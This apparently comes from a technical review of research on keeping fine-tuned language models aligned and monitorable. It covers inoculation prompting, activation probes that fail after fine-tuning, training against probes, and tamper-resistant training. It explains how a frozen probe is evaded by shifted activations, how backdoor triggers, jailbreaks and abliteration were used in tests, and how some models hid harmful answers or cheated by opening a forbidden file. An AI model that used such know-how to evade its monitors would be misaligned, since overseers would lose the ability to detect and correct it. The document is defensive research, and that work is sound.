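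How well inoculation works depends on the training setup. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, repeating the inoculation prompt produced 21.6% misaligned answers if another model had written the training answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Including written reasoning in the data also helped in DeepSeek-V3.1. These findings may partly explain why Anthropic has had better results with reinforcement learning, where models write their own answers and reason first. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in that setting, and has begun using the method to train Claude.

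Later work has weakened the cue. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English description of the trait with a newly trained token, so that users can't type the description back in. On its main tasks, typing the description after ordinary inoculation made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 8% after training with the new token. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) leaves the inoculation prompt off a clean 5% of the examples. On average, giving these examples varied neutral prompts made the unwanted trait appear less often when nobody had asked for it.

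Dubiński and colleagues didn't test preventative steering, KL regularisation, BLOCK-EM or Kaczér and colleagues' selected examples, though they regard the last as a form of dilution. Grant and colleagues offer one hint about preventative steering. Most of the malice that remained after their training disappeared when they changed the system prompt, so what the model had learned depended partly on the context of its training. A provider would have to search for contexts where the malice appears, and without knowing which training examples were harmful, it might not think to try some of them, such as a question about a fishing trip.

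### Hostile customers and public weights

Tan and colleagues came closest to testing a deliberate attack. They mixed 6,000 examples of secure code with 6,000 of insecure code, and put a secret trigger in the prompts for the insecure ones. Without a defence, the trained model was misaligned whenever the trigger appeared. Inoculation greatly reduced this when the inoculation prompt said that the assistant was malicious only if the user's message contained "an unusual token". A prompt that called the assistant malicious without mentioning any trigger was much less effective. The defender therefore had to guess that the attack would use a trigger, but didn't need to know what the trigger was.

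A hostile customer of a hosted model still chooses the fine-tuning data, but none of these studies let an attacker revise the data after seeing how the defence performed. Misalignment returned under BLOCK-EM without any attempt at evasion, which is a bad sign for how it would perform in such a test. Probe-based penalties raise a similar problem.

These methods affect only the training during which they run, so a developer can't protect public weights by using them before release. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which KL regularisation prevented emergent misalignment, but a little further training without it made the model broadly misaligned.

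## Activation monitors on a model that has since been fine-tuned

Constraining a customer's fine-tuning doesn't always work, so a provider will also want to monitor the resulting model. The easiest way is to keep using a monitor that worked on the original model. This is often a frozen probe, which the developer trained on the original model's activations and hasn't updated since.

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations and often makes frozen probes much less accurate, even when nobody is trying to evade them. A provider that can run both versions of the model can usually repair the probes with little effort. However, most of this evidence comes from monitors for harmful requests, private data and similar properties. Identity is probably harder to monitor this way.

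### How Duan tested frozen probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of probe on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each probe reads the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers. The first kind detects harmful requests, the second personal information, and the third high-stakes situations in synthetic examples. Duan calls the fourth a refusal monitor, but its task is to tell unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe.

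Duan then changed the models in twelve ways without changing the probes. Five of the changes were forms of compression (quantisation), which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. Three were LoRA add-ons, trained on general instructions, on safe refusals or on removing personal information from text. Three more merged these add-ons permanently into the weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains an add-on for a compressed model, here on safety data. Duan tested five probes at each of six layers. Three of the compression methods weren't available for Gemma, which left 2,520 test cells.

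Duan measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. If two harmful requests score 3 and 5 and two harmless ones score 1 and 4, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a "big drop" and treated any probe that ended below 0.70 as unusable.

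### Compression and fine-tuning

Compression caused big drops in 1.9% of cells and left no probe unusable. LoRA caused big drops in 43% of cells, whether or not Duan merged the adapter into the weights, and QLoRA did so in 54%. About 14% of the cells in each of these groups became unusable. According to Duan, this is because compression methods are designed to preserve what a model computes, whereas fine-tuning is not.

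The QLoRA figure covers only safety training, while the LoRA figure averages three kinds of training data, so the higher QLoRA figure doesn't show that fine-tuning a compressed model is worse for monitors. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained LoRA and QLoRA adapters on the same refusal data and found no consistent difference between them.

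The property that a probe detects mattered as much as the kind of update:

| Monitor | Median AUC before the update | Big drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% | 4% |
| Refusal | 0.99 | 8% | 0% |

These rates include the compressed models, which accounted for 16 of the 768 big drops. On fine-tuned models alone, the rate must have been between 82% and 86% for the privacy probes and between 8% and 12% for the refusal probes.

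Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail of the text, which fine-tuning can displace more easily than a broad concept such as harm. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the models specifically on handling personal information. But training on refusals barely damaged the refusal probes, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break its monitor.

Bakker and Louizos found the refusal monitor less stable. They used the same test prompts and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on only 256 or 512 refusal examples. AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.08 in the 7-billion-parameter model, which Duan had also used, and by 0.08 to 0.10 in a 3-billion-parameter one. Even if a monitor has survived one update, a provider therefore can't assume that it will survive a similar one.

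### What AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If fine-tuning shifts them all equally, as in the earlier activation cap example, the AUC stays the same even though a fixed threshold stops working. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes this failure in models trained against a probe's score. The frozen probe stopped flagging harmful text, although harmful and harmless text remained separable. Duan's figures could therefore understate how often a monitor with a fixed threshold would fail.

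Small losses in AUC can also hide larger losses at the strict thresholds that providers need. When Duan allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless examples, the share of high-stakes cases that the probes caught fell by a median of 12 percentage points, while the median fall in AUC for the same monitor was only 0.014.

### Evidence that the signal moves

A probe can fail because the model no longer represents the property or because it represents it differently. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. For example, if an update had lowered a probe's AUC from 0.95 to 0.85, a new probe would typically reach about 0.948. In most of these cases, the activations still contained the information, but the old probe's direction no longer matched it.

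How far the signal moves may depend on which tokens the probe reads. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training, using the task of judging whether a human or an AI had written a text. Probes trained on the earlier version lost little accuracy on the later one when they read activations at the words of the text, but transferred less well at the position where the model forms its answer. Similarly, in Duan's check of 12 cells, fine-tuning lowered AUC by 0.082 for probes that read the model's response and by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

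This is a problem for identity monitors, because persona vectors and the Assistant Axis come from activations averaged over the model's responses. A monitor based on them would read activations at the response tokens, where these studies found the larger changes.

### Realigning a probe

Training a new probe requires labelled examples. Duan also tested a repair that requires none. It translates the updated model's activations back into the form that the old probe expects:

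1. Collect a set of prompts, without labelling them.
2. Run each prompt through the original and the updated model, and save the two activations, h and h′, from the layer that the probe reads.
3. Find the matrix A that brings Ah′ as close as possible to h across all the prompts.
4. When monitoring the updated model, multiply each new activation by A before giving it to the old probe.

In the earlier toy example with direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), fine-tuning might move each number in an activation one place to the right, with the last number going to the front. An activation of (1, −2, 2), with a projection of −1.0, would become (2, 1, −2), with a projection of 2.0. The old monitor would then classify an unwanted character as the assistant. Realignment, fitted on the pairs, moves every number one place back to the left, which returns the projection to −1.0.

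Duan tried this in 216 cells. The old probe was still accurate enough in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the probe in the other 111. This was a lenient criterion, since a probe needed to regain only half of its lost AUC to count as repaired. But recovery was nearly complete for the two most fragile monitors. Fine-tuning had lowered the privacy probes' AUC by 0.13 to 0.15, and the best realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861; the original was 0.855. When Duan shuffled the pairs so that the two activations came from different prompts, the resulting maps made the probes worse.

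A provider often still has the labelled prompts it used to build the monitor. Their labels still apply, because a harmful request is harmful whichever model receives it, so the provider could train a new probe on them. Realignment is more useful when the labelled prompts are no longer available or when many probes use the same layer, since one map works for all of them.

Duan also built a predictor of which probes an update would damage, using only information available before the update. A provider that could recheck only 30% of the cells would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops by following the predictor's ranking than by using simpler methods. The predictor had no clear advantage on a model it hadn't seen, so a provider would still have to measure the damage.

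### What kind of change realignment can undo

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reports a more extreme case, apparently in small models trained from scratch on synthetic stories. Probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Fitting an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations restored it in all nine cases tested, some of which involved separately trained models.

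Dingeto then restricted the map to find out what kind of change it had to undo. A rotation, like the one in the toy example, turns all the activations together and preserves the angles between them. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and nearly full recovery also required stretching or skewing the activations along 16 to 64 dimensions. Only one of the three cases compared successive versions of the same model, so the exact proportions may not apply to fine-tuning in general. Still, the results suggest that rotating a single persona vector may not be enough, because the relations between directions change as well.

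Realignment can't restore information that the model has lost. In another experiment, Dingeto trained the small language model Pythia-160M with an extra objective that made certain recent words easy for a probe to detect. After 250 steps of ordinary training without that objective, the AUC of new probes had fallen from 0.98–0.99 to 0.83–0.85, and it kept falling towards the level of a model never trained with the objective. The model probably had little use for this information, since altering it barely affected behaviour. The assistant character affects almost every reply, so routine fine-tuning seems less likely to erase it, but an attacker may train the model specifically to stop using it.

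### Probes that tolerate updates better

Bakker and Louizos tried to avoid the problem by changing the probe's input. They chose a fixed set of example prompts as anchors and described each new activation by its angles to the anchors' activations. The best version joined the activations from six layers before measuring the angles.

After the same refusal training, these probes lost at most 0.012 AUC in the 7-billion-parameter model and between 0.033 and 0.042 in the smaller one. In the larger model, probes using angles from a single layer were less stable than ordinary probes in nearly every setting, so much of the benefit there seems to come from combining layers.

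Unlike realignment, this method needs no preparation after each update, because the provider can keep using the original model's anchor activations. Recomputing them with the updated model didn't reliably help. But Bakker and Louizos tested the method on small amounts of well-intentioned safety training, which is very different from a hostile customer's data.

### Who can make the repair

To realign a probe, the defender has to run the same prompts through the original and the updated model and read the activations of both. A fine-tuning service can do this for every customer's model before deploying it. A company that hosts fine-tuned versions of an open model can also do this, because it can download the original.

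The developer of an open model usually can't repair the monitor after fine-tuning, because it doesn't have the versions people fine-tune privately. If someone publishes a fine-tuned version, the developer can download it and fit a map, but can't make anyone run the repaired monitor.

### Persona directions across versions of a model

Duan's four monitors all detect properties of the prompt rather than the model's identity. Those properties stay the same when the model changes. Identity is a property of the model and can change with it, which undermines the reasoning behind realignment.

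Suppose fine-tuning on a customer's data has made a model malicious by default. The provider runs ordinary prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. On these prompts, the original model responds as the assistant and the new one as the malicious character, so the map learns to convert the malicious character's activations into the assistant's. The monitor would then classify the malicious character as the assistant. Recalibrating the activation cap on a hostile fine-tune creates the same problem.

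The provider could instead have both models read the same finished conversations, with replies written by many different characters, so that the text determines who is speaking in each pair. This might work better, but a malicious model could also represent an assistant's reply differently than the original model does.

Under some conditions, a frozen persona vector would still work after fine-tuning. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that fine-tuning can effectively add a constant vector to a model's activations. If that vector is a multiple of a persona vector v, the fine-tuning is equivalent to steering along v, and the projection onto v rises by exactly the amount added. They cite the original work on persona vectors, which found that the vectors predict the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. The old vector works as a monitor in this case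 because the fine-tuning changed how strongly the model expresses the trait without changing how the model represents it.

Persona vectors also keep some of their effect over much longer training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* follows directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour through 17 stages of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. The earliest usable directions can still steer the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity with the directions at the end of pretraining is only about 0.3. But in a second model, Apertus-8B, directions for evil from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the chat version.

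When a direction has moved this far, the old one is harder to use for monitoring than for steering, because scaling up a steering vector strengthens its effect, but scaling up a monitor's projections also scales up their noise. Suppose the average projections of two characters differ by 3 standard deviations along the true direction, giving an AUC of 0.98 if the projections are normally distributed. Along a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the true one and equal noise, they would differ by only 0.9 standard deviations, and the AUC would be 0.74. Successful steering with an old direction is therefore weak evidence that a monitor could still use it.

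Projections onto the Assistant Axis can be hard to interpret after fine-tuning. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, fine-tuned the chat version of OLMo-3-7B to give better personal advice. When they ran one fine-tuned version's replies through the original model, the average projection was 0.06 standard deviations lower than for the original model's own replies. When they used the fine-tuned model's activations for the same replies, the shift was about 0.63 standard deviations. The larger shift could mean that the model's character had changed in a way its replies didn't show, or that fine-tuning had changed how the model represents the same text. The projection alone can't distinguish the two.

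A provider could avoid the ambiguity by having the original model read every reply and monitoring the original model's activations. The customer's training can't change that model, so the direction remains valid. This method detected an obvious change of character in versions that Kumar and colleagues trained to imitate advice from Reddit users. These versions projected about half a standard deviation lower on the Assistant Axis, and one of them shifted by 2.4 standard deviations towards impoliteness.

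Although the change could be detected, an attempt to reverse it didn't improve the quality of the imitation model's advice. Kumar and colleagues capped the model's activations using limits taken from the original model. They didn't check whether the cap had kept the projection above its limit, so it may not have worked as intended.

Reading replies with the original model adds roughly the compute of running a second model over every conversation. It also gives up the main advantage of an activation monitor over a text filter, because the original model receives only the text that the fine-tuned model wrote. This monitor will not detect a model that has changed internally but still writes like the assistant.

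## Training a model against its own monitor

Routine fine-tuning can make a monitor out of date by accident. Training a model to score well on the monitor puts more direct pressure on it, because this rewards any change that improves the score, whether or not the model behaves better. In September 2026, Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen studied this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. A fixed probe soon stopped working, and the model hardly improved. Behaviour improved a great deal when the researchers kept refitting the probe to the changing model.

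These probes detected harmfulness and dishonesty, not identity. But persona vectors and the Assistant Axis are also fixed directions in activation space, so a model could similarly learn to change its persona in ways those directions don't capture.

### The probe loss

The researchers wanted to make unsafe models safer, using only activations to identify what was wrong. For harmfulness, they used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no moderation mechanism, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had removed by abliteration. Both models comply with most harmful requests. For honesty, they used the reasoning model Qwen3-14B.

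They first fitted a harmfulness probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from an existing dataset. The probe gives each token a score z, which is positive if the text looks harmful. Training then took only 50 steps. In each one, the model wrote answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, the probe scored them, and the researchers adjusted a LoRA add-on to reduce

L = L_probe + βL_KL, where L_probe = average over answer tokens of max(0, 1 + z).

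A token with a score of 2 adds a loss of 3, and a token with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. This term doesn't specify what a good answer looks like, so a model could minimise it by writing nonsense. The second term, a KL anchor, limits this risk by applying KL regularisation to ordinary, harmless exchanges, with strength β.

The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe. In the frozen regime, they never changed it. In the continuously updated regime, after every step they ran the 1,500 labelled answers through the new version of the model and trained the probe further on the resulting activations. In the retrained regime, they fitted a new probe from scratch after every step. They tried each regime with a single linear probe and with a set of 16 non-linear probes, which flags text as harmful if any of the 16 does.

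### Harmfulness, honesty and utility

The table gives harmfulness scores for answers to 40 requests that the researchers kept out of training. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully and usefully harmful).

| Regime | Mistral, one probe | Mistral, 16 probes | Llama, one probe | Llama, 16 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
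| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Retrained | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

For comparison, the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09.

From each run, the researchers took the least harmful version that kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on three benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. This rule excluded any version with a large average loss of ability, but individual scores still changed. In Llama trained against 16 updated probes, mathematics rose from 50% to 56% and instruction following fell from 58% to 51%, though with 100 questions in each test, these changes could be mostly noise.

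The researchers also compared their method on Mistral with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers to the same prompt. The probe loss gave a better balance of safety and ability with 500 to 1,000 pairs of answers, but the two methods did about equally well with 5,000 pairs.

The researchers report honesty results only for continuously updated probes. On 100 questions from MASK, the benchmark of honesty under pressure, Qwen's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with linear probes at 16 layers, 0.70 with sets of 16 non-linear probes, and 0.75 with sets of 16 linear probes. The researchers used these same 100 questions to choose the most honest version of each model, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

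One MASK question comes close to testing identity. The model plays a public relations assistant and must answer yes or no to an awkward question about its client. The original Qwen falsely answered "no". The version trained against linear probes truthfully answered "yes", even though its role gave it a reason to lie.

### How activations escape a frozen probe

In the frozen runs, the probe loss fell to zero while harmfulness on the main test set stayed above 0.40. To see how this can happen, suppose each activation has two numbers, (x, y), and the original probe computes z = x − 2. Suppose also that a typical harmful answer has the activation (4, 1) and a typical harmless one has (0, 1).

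| Situation | Harmful answer | Harmless answer | Scores | Loss on the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 and −2 | 3 |
| Everything shifts by −3, frozen probe z = x − 2 | (1, 1) | (−3, 1) | −1 and −5 | 0 |
| Same activations, refitted probe z = x + 1 | (1, 1) | (−3, 1) | 2 and −2 | 3 |

In the second row, training has subtracted 3 from the first number of every activation. The harmful answer is now on the safe side of the fixed boundary and adds no loss, although the model still writes it. The two answers are as far apart as before, so the activations still distinguish harmful from harmless. Only the boundary is out of date, like the threshold in the earlier activation cap example.

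Libon and colleagues observed this pattern in the real models. The frozen probe's average score fell for both harmful and harmless text until the average for harmful text crossed the boundary. In Llama, the activations as a whole had crossed it within the first five steps.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum post from March 2026, gives the intuition that training takes the easiest route to a lower loss, and rotating one representation slightly is much quicker than changing the circuits that produce a behaviour. The penalty in BLOCK-EM was similarly misleading because it stayed near zero while misalignment came back.

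### Why refitting helps

The third row of the table shows the same shifted activations with a refitted probe. The labelled answers shifted along with everything else, so the new boundary separates them again. The harmful answer adds a loss of 3, the same as before the shift.

Training can also move the distinction to the other number, but this evades the probe only until the probe is refitted. Suppose training changes the harmful activation to (−1, 3) and the harmless one to (−1, −1). The probe z = x + 1 now gives both a score of 0, but a refitted probe, z = y − 1, scores them 2 and −2. The refitted probe points at a right angle to the previous one. In the experiments, the updated probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their original directions.

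With a refitted probe, the loss stays low only if the activations for the model's own answers resemble those for the labelled harmless texts more than those for the harmful ones. The most dependable way to do this is probably to stop writing harmful answers, but it isn't the only way. Libon and colleagues note that in earlier work, training on probe feedback sometimes produced evasion instead of better behaviour, depending on the detector, the training algorithm and the regularisation.

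### Answers without refusals

The trained models became less harmful without learning to refuse. The selected versions trained against updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama said that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. When asked for a script to mine cryptocurrency on someone else's computer, it wrote code that looked plausible but called functions that don't exist. Many other answers, especially Mistral's, broke down into repetition or nonsense.

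Some of these results are bad for identity even where they are good for safety. The usual assistant openly declines such requests, but these models often pretended to help or seemed to misunderstand. Llama called one request about suicide "a wonderful topic", then gave advice on supporting people at risk. In one of its rare refusals, it declined to write malware and said its purpose was to promote healthy habits. The researchers didn't measure how often the models misdescribed themselves, but the probe loss doesn't reward accurate self-description, and the KL anchor preserves the assistant's manner only on harmless exchanges.

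The models refused at most 6% of safe requests that merely sound dangerous, so they did not become overcautious. The honesty training had no comparable side effects. Qwen's answers stayed coherent and usually challenged the false premise or admitted what the original model had concealed.

### Resistance to later attacks

Libon and colleagues then attacked the finished models with two standard jailbreaks. The first adds an optimised string to the prompt, and the second forces the answer to open with a phrase of agreement. Both had little effect on the versions trained against 16 updated probes. Mistral scored 0.01 under both and Llama 0.07. By comparison, the second jailbreak raised the ordinary safety-trained Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.59. The researchers did not adapt these attacks to the defence, so they treat the results as a proof of concept, not as evidence of security.

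Abliteration also failed against the models trained with continuously updated probes, changing their harmfulness scores by between −0.03 and +0.07, whereas it raised the ordinary Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.76. It likely failed because the probe-trained models rarely refuse, so removing the refusal direction has little effect on them. Retrained probes gave weaker protection, and abliteration raised harmfulness by 0.18 to 0.22 in three of the four models.

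Further fine-tuning was far more damaging. The researchers trained four of their Llama models on 400 conversations, varying the share that was harmful. When every conversation was harmless, the score of the model trained against 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, and that of one trained against a retrained probe rose from 0.08 to 0.91. The ordinary safety-trained Llama barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.12. When at least 20% of the conversations were harmful, every model, including the ordinary one, scored between 0.66 and 0.87.

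The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further training overrode their safety training because it was only a small LoRA change on top of an abliterated model. If so, the same probe loss might last longer in a model that was safe to begin with. For now, a fine-tuning service could not rely on probe training done before the customer's data arrived. It would have to apply the probe loss during or after the customer's training, and the study tested neither.

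### Reading the property afterwards

A provider that trains against a probe still needs a way to monitor the resulting model. Libon and colleagues found that new linear probes fitted to the finished models worked almost as well as probes on the original models. For harmfulness, the best layer's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the original Mistral and 0.89 for the original Llama. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the originals. New probes also worked on the models from the frozen regime, which fits the finding that harmful and harmless text had stayed apart.

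However, the texts used with the new probes came from other models or datasets. The results show that the trained model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless texts, but not that a probe would detect subtler misbehaviour by the model itself that the training had failed to remove.

The original probe, trained before fine-tuning, does much worse than the updated one. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, reran the updated-probe method on the same two kinds of model. The original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.64 in Mistral and to 0.52 in Llama, which is close to guessing. A uniform shift in the probe's scores would have left AUC unchanged, so the direction must have moved.

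Much of the damage seems to come from passing the training signal through the probe. In Libon and colleagues' method, which does this, the model learns how to change its activations to lower the probe's score for a given answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score only affects which answers are encouraged. Fel and colleagues compared the two on number puzzles whose solutions were in a file the model was not allowed to open. Both kinds of training nearly eliminated the cheating. The original probe's balanced accuracy (0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when the signal passed through the probe, but was still between 0.87 and 0.90 when it did not. Newly fitted probes reached 0.97 or 0.98 in every case.

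They also took the harmfulness score from a frozen copy of the original model as it read the answers of the model in training. The model in training can't change the copy's activations, so it can improve its score only by changing what it writes. This reduced harmfulness on the main test set to 0.01 in both models, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for the updated-probe method, and the original probe kept an AUC of 0.84 or 0.85. But it also increased refusals of safe requests. Mistral answered 80% of them, down from 98%.

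### The dispute over interpretability in training

Many people in AI safety think that developers should never train on interpretability signals. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two well-known statements of this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", and in 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz named the practice "the most forbidden technique". They argue that developers need interpretability tools to detect misbehaviour, and that training against a tool rewards bad behaviour the tool doesn't detect as much as good behaviour, so developers can't tell afterwards which the model has learned. Byrnes thinks this is right for language models, and that the practice is defensible only in a different design, where the reward can't directly change the part of the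 system that the tool monitors.

Nanda (2026) replies in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that whether activations are a worse proxy than outputs is an empirical question. Some things may be much easier to specify using activations, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough to serve as the final test that the objection is meant to protect.

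Nanda thought a developer who trains against a frozen probe could probably fit another one later, but worried that refitting the probe throughout training might teach the model to represent things in ways that no probe can read. Nanda also expected refitting to make the training more effective, and Libon and colleagues confirmed this. They found little sign of the harm, except that some later layers became harder to read when they refitted the probe. But their runs lasted 30 to 50 steps, which may be too short to test Nanda's prediction that refitting would eventually break probes.

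The study is therefore good evidence against an absolute ban but weak evidence that the practice is safe. It shows that one simple kind of monitor can be rebuilt after brief training in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. None of those models had a hidden aim that it could have kept while passing the probe, which is the case that most worries objectors.

Banning training against monitors would not keep them accurate either. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used DPO to train a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters to write fewer toxic replies. A probe fitted after training had an AUC of only 0.77 when an ordinary text classifier had chosen the preferred replies, compared with 0.93 when a probe had chosen them. This was a single run of a small model, so the gap may not be reliable. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*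 (2026) reports a similar loss under reinforcement learning on a coding reward that involved no probe. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and refitting the probe raised it only to 0.792.

The 2026 forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers should use some measures of good behaviour in training and keep others for evaluation. Another post from that year, *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, adds that the held-out measures must be uncorrelated with the ones used in training. By that standard, a new linear probe for the same property, fitted on the same kind of data, is a rather weak check. An audit of the model's behaviour, or a probe for a different property, would be more independent.

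### When the trainer is hostile

In all of these experiments, the defender chose the loss, ran the training and did any refitting of the probe. An attacker with the weights would do none of this for the defender's benefit. The frozen regime comes closest to an attack, because the probe stays fixed while the model trains. In that regime, a probe failed within a few steps even though the researchers were trying to make the model safer. A published persona vector or Assistant Axis is just as fixed, and anyone training a private copy of the model can read it.

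A company that hosts other people's fine-tuned models could respond by fitting a new probe to each one. This might well work for harmfulness, which new probes detected even after the model was trained against a frozen probe. But that training rewarded only a low score on one probe. Someone could instead train a model to evade every probe the host might fit, and these results don't show what a new probe could still detect.

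A fine-tuning service is in a better position, because it could add a probe loss to the customer's training and keep refitting the probe as the model changed. The customer's examples would then train the model towards the unwanted behaviour while the probe loss trained it away. Libon and colleagues applied the two kinds of training only one after the other, and the later one overrode the earlier.

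## Tamper-resistant training of open-weight models

Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep an open-weight model's safeguards working after other people fine-tune or edit the model. The developer has to finish these safeguards before release, whereas a fine-tuning service can keep refitting its probes as a model changes.

In tests published in 2026, most tamper-resistant training methods delayed attackers without stopping them, and some of the more resistant ones made models much less useful. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data has worked better. But identity is a disposition rather than a body of knowledge, so a developer can't simply leave other identities out of the data.

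Developers of defences have tended to overestimate them. According to Casper and colleagues, papers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, whereas outside testers have found that even the best defences last only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. (A step is one update of the weights.)

### TAR: training against simulated attacks

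In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. At each training step, the developer copies the model, attacks the copy with a short run of harmful fine-tuning, and measures how much harm the attacked copy can do. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The quantity to minimise is

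L = λ_TR · average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

Here θ is the model's weights, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and the two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness. L_TR is the penalty for harm after the attack. L_retain preserves ordinary ability by penalizing both the model's usual error on harmless text and the squared distance between its activations on that text and the activations it had before TAR.

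Minimising L_TR exactly would take a great deal of computation, because it requires tracing how each weight affects every step of the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. They work out which change would make the attacked copy safer, then make that change to the original.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. For dangerous knowledge, the researchers trained the attacked copy to spread its probability evenly over possible next words, so that it could only guess. This blocked the simulated attacks from beginning to end. When they instead tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, the model learned to produce a huge error in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. For refusal, they used the DPO loss, which trains the attacked copy to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

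TAR's original results for restricting knowledge were strong. The tests used Llama 3 8B Instruct and multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing gives 25%. The undefended model scored 70.5%. The TAR model averaged 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with 61.3% for the best of the other methods. Its scores for chemical security and cybersecurity were even closer to guessing, at 27.1% and 28.6%.

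TAR's results were much weaker for refusal. After five attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% of the time against the model's ordinary refusal training. TAR also reduced a conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. In the knowledge experiments, accuracy on unrelated subjects fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that some kinds of fine-tuning still defeated their safeguards, and expected later work to fix this easily. In later tests, other researchers found that small changes to the training setup, including a different random seed, could overturn the paper's conclusions.

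### SEAM: making harmful training destructive

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, which is designed so that an attacker who removes a model's refusals through harmful fine-tuning also makes the model useless.

Fine-tuning follows a gradient, which is the list of weight changes that would increase the error fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_a be the gradient on harmful answers and g_b the gradient on ordinary tasks. An attack step of size η changes the weights by −ηg_a, which changes the error on ordinary tasks by approximately

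−η⟨g_a, g_b⟩.

Suppose g_a = (1, 2) and η = 0.1. If g_b = (2, 1), the two gradients have a product of 4, so the attack step also lowers the ordinary error by 0.4. If g_b = (−2, −1), the product is −4 and the same step raises the ordinary error by 0.4. SEAM trains the model towards the second situation, using the cosine similarity of the two gradients as a loss:

L_sd = ⟨g_a, g_b⟩ / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖).

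In the example, L_sd falls from 0.8 to −0.8. The complete objective is

L = L_ul + αL_up + βL_sd,

where α and β are weights. L_ul rewards a high error on harmful answers. This moves the model further from them, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage on the way. L_up is the ordinary error on refusals of harmful requests, and it keeps the model stable and safe before any attack.

Minimising L_sd directly would require the second derivatives of the error with respect to billions of weights. Wang and colleagues avoid computing these by changing the weights slightly, recomputing the gradients, and using the difference between the old and new gradients as an estimate.

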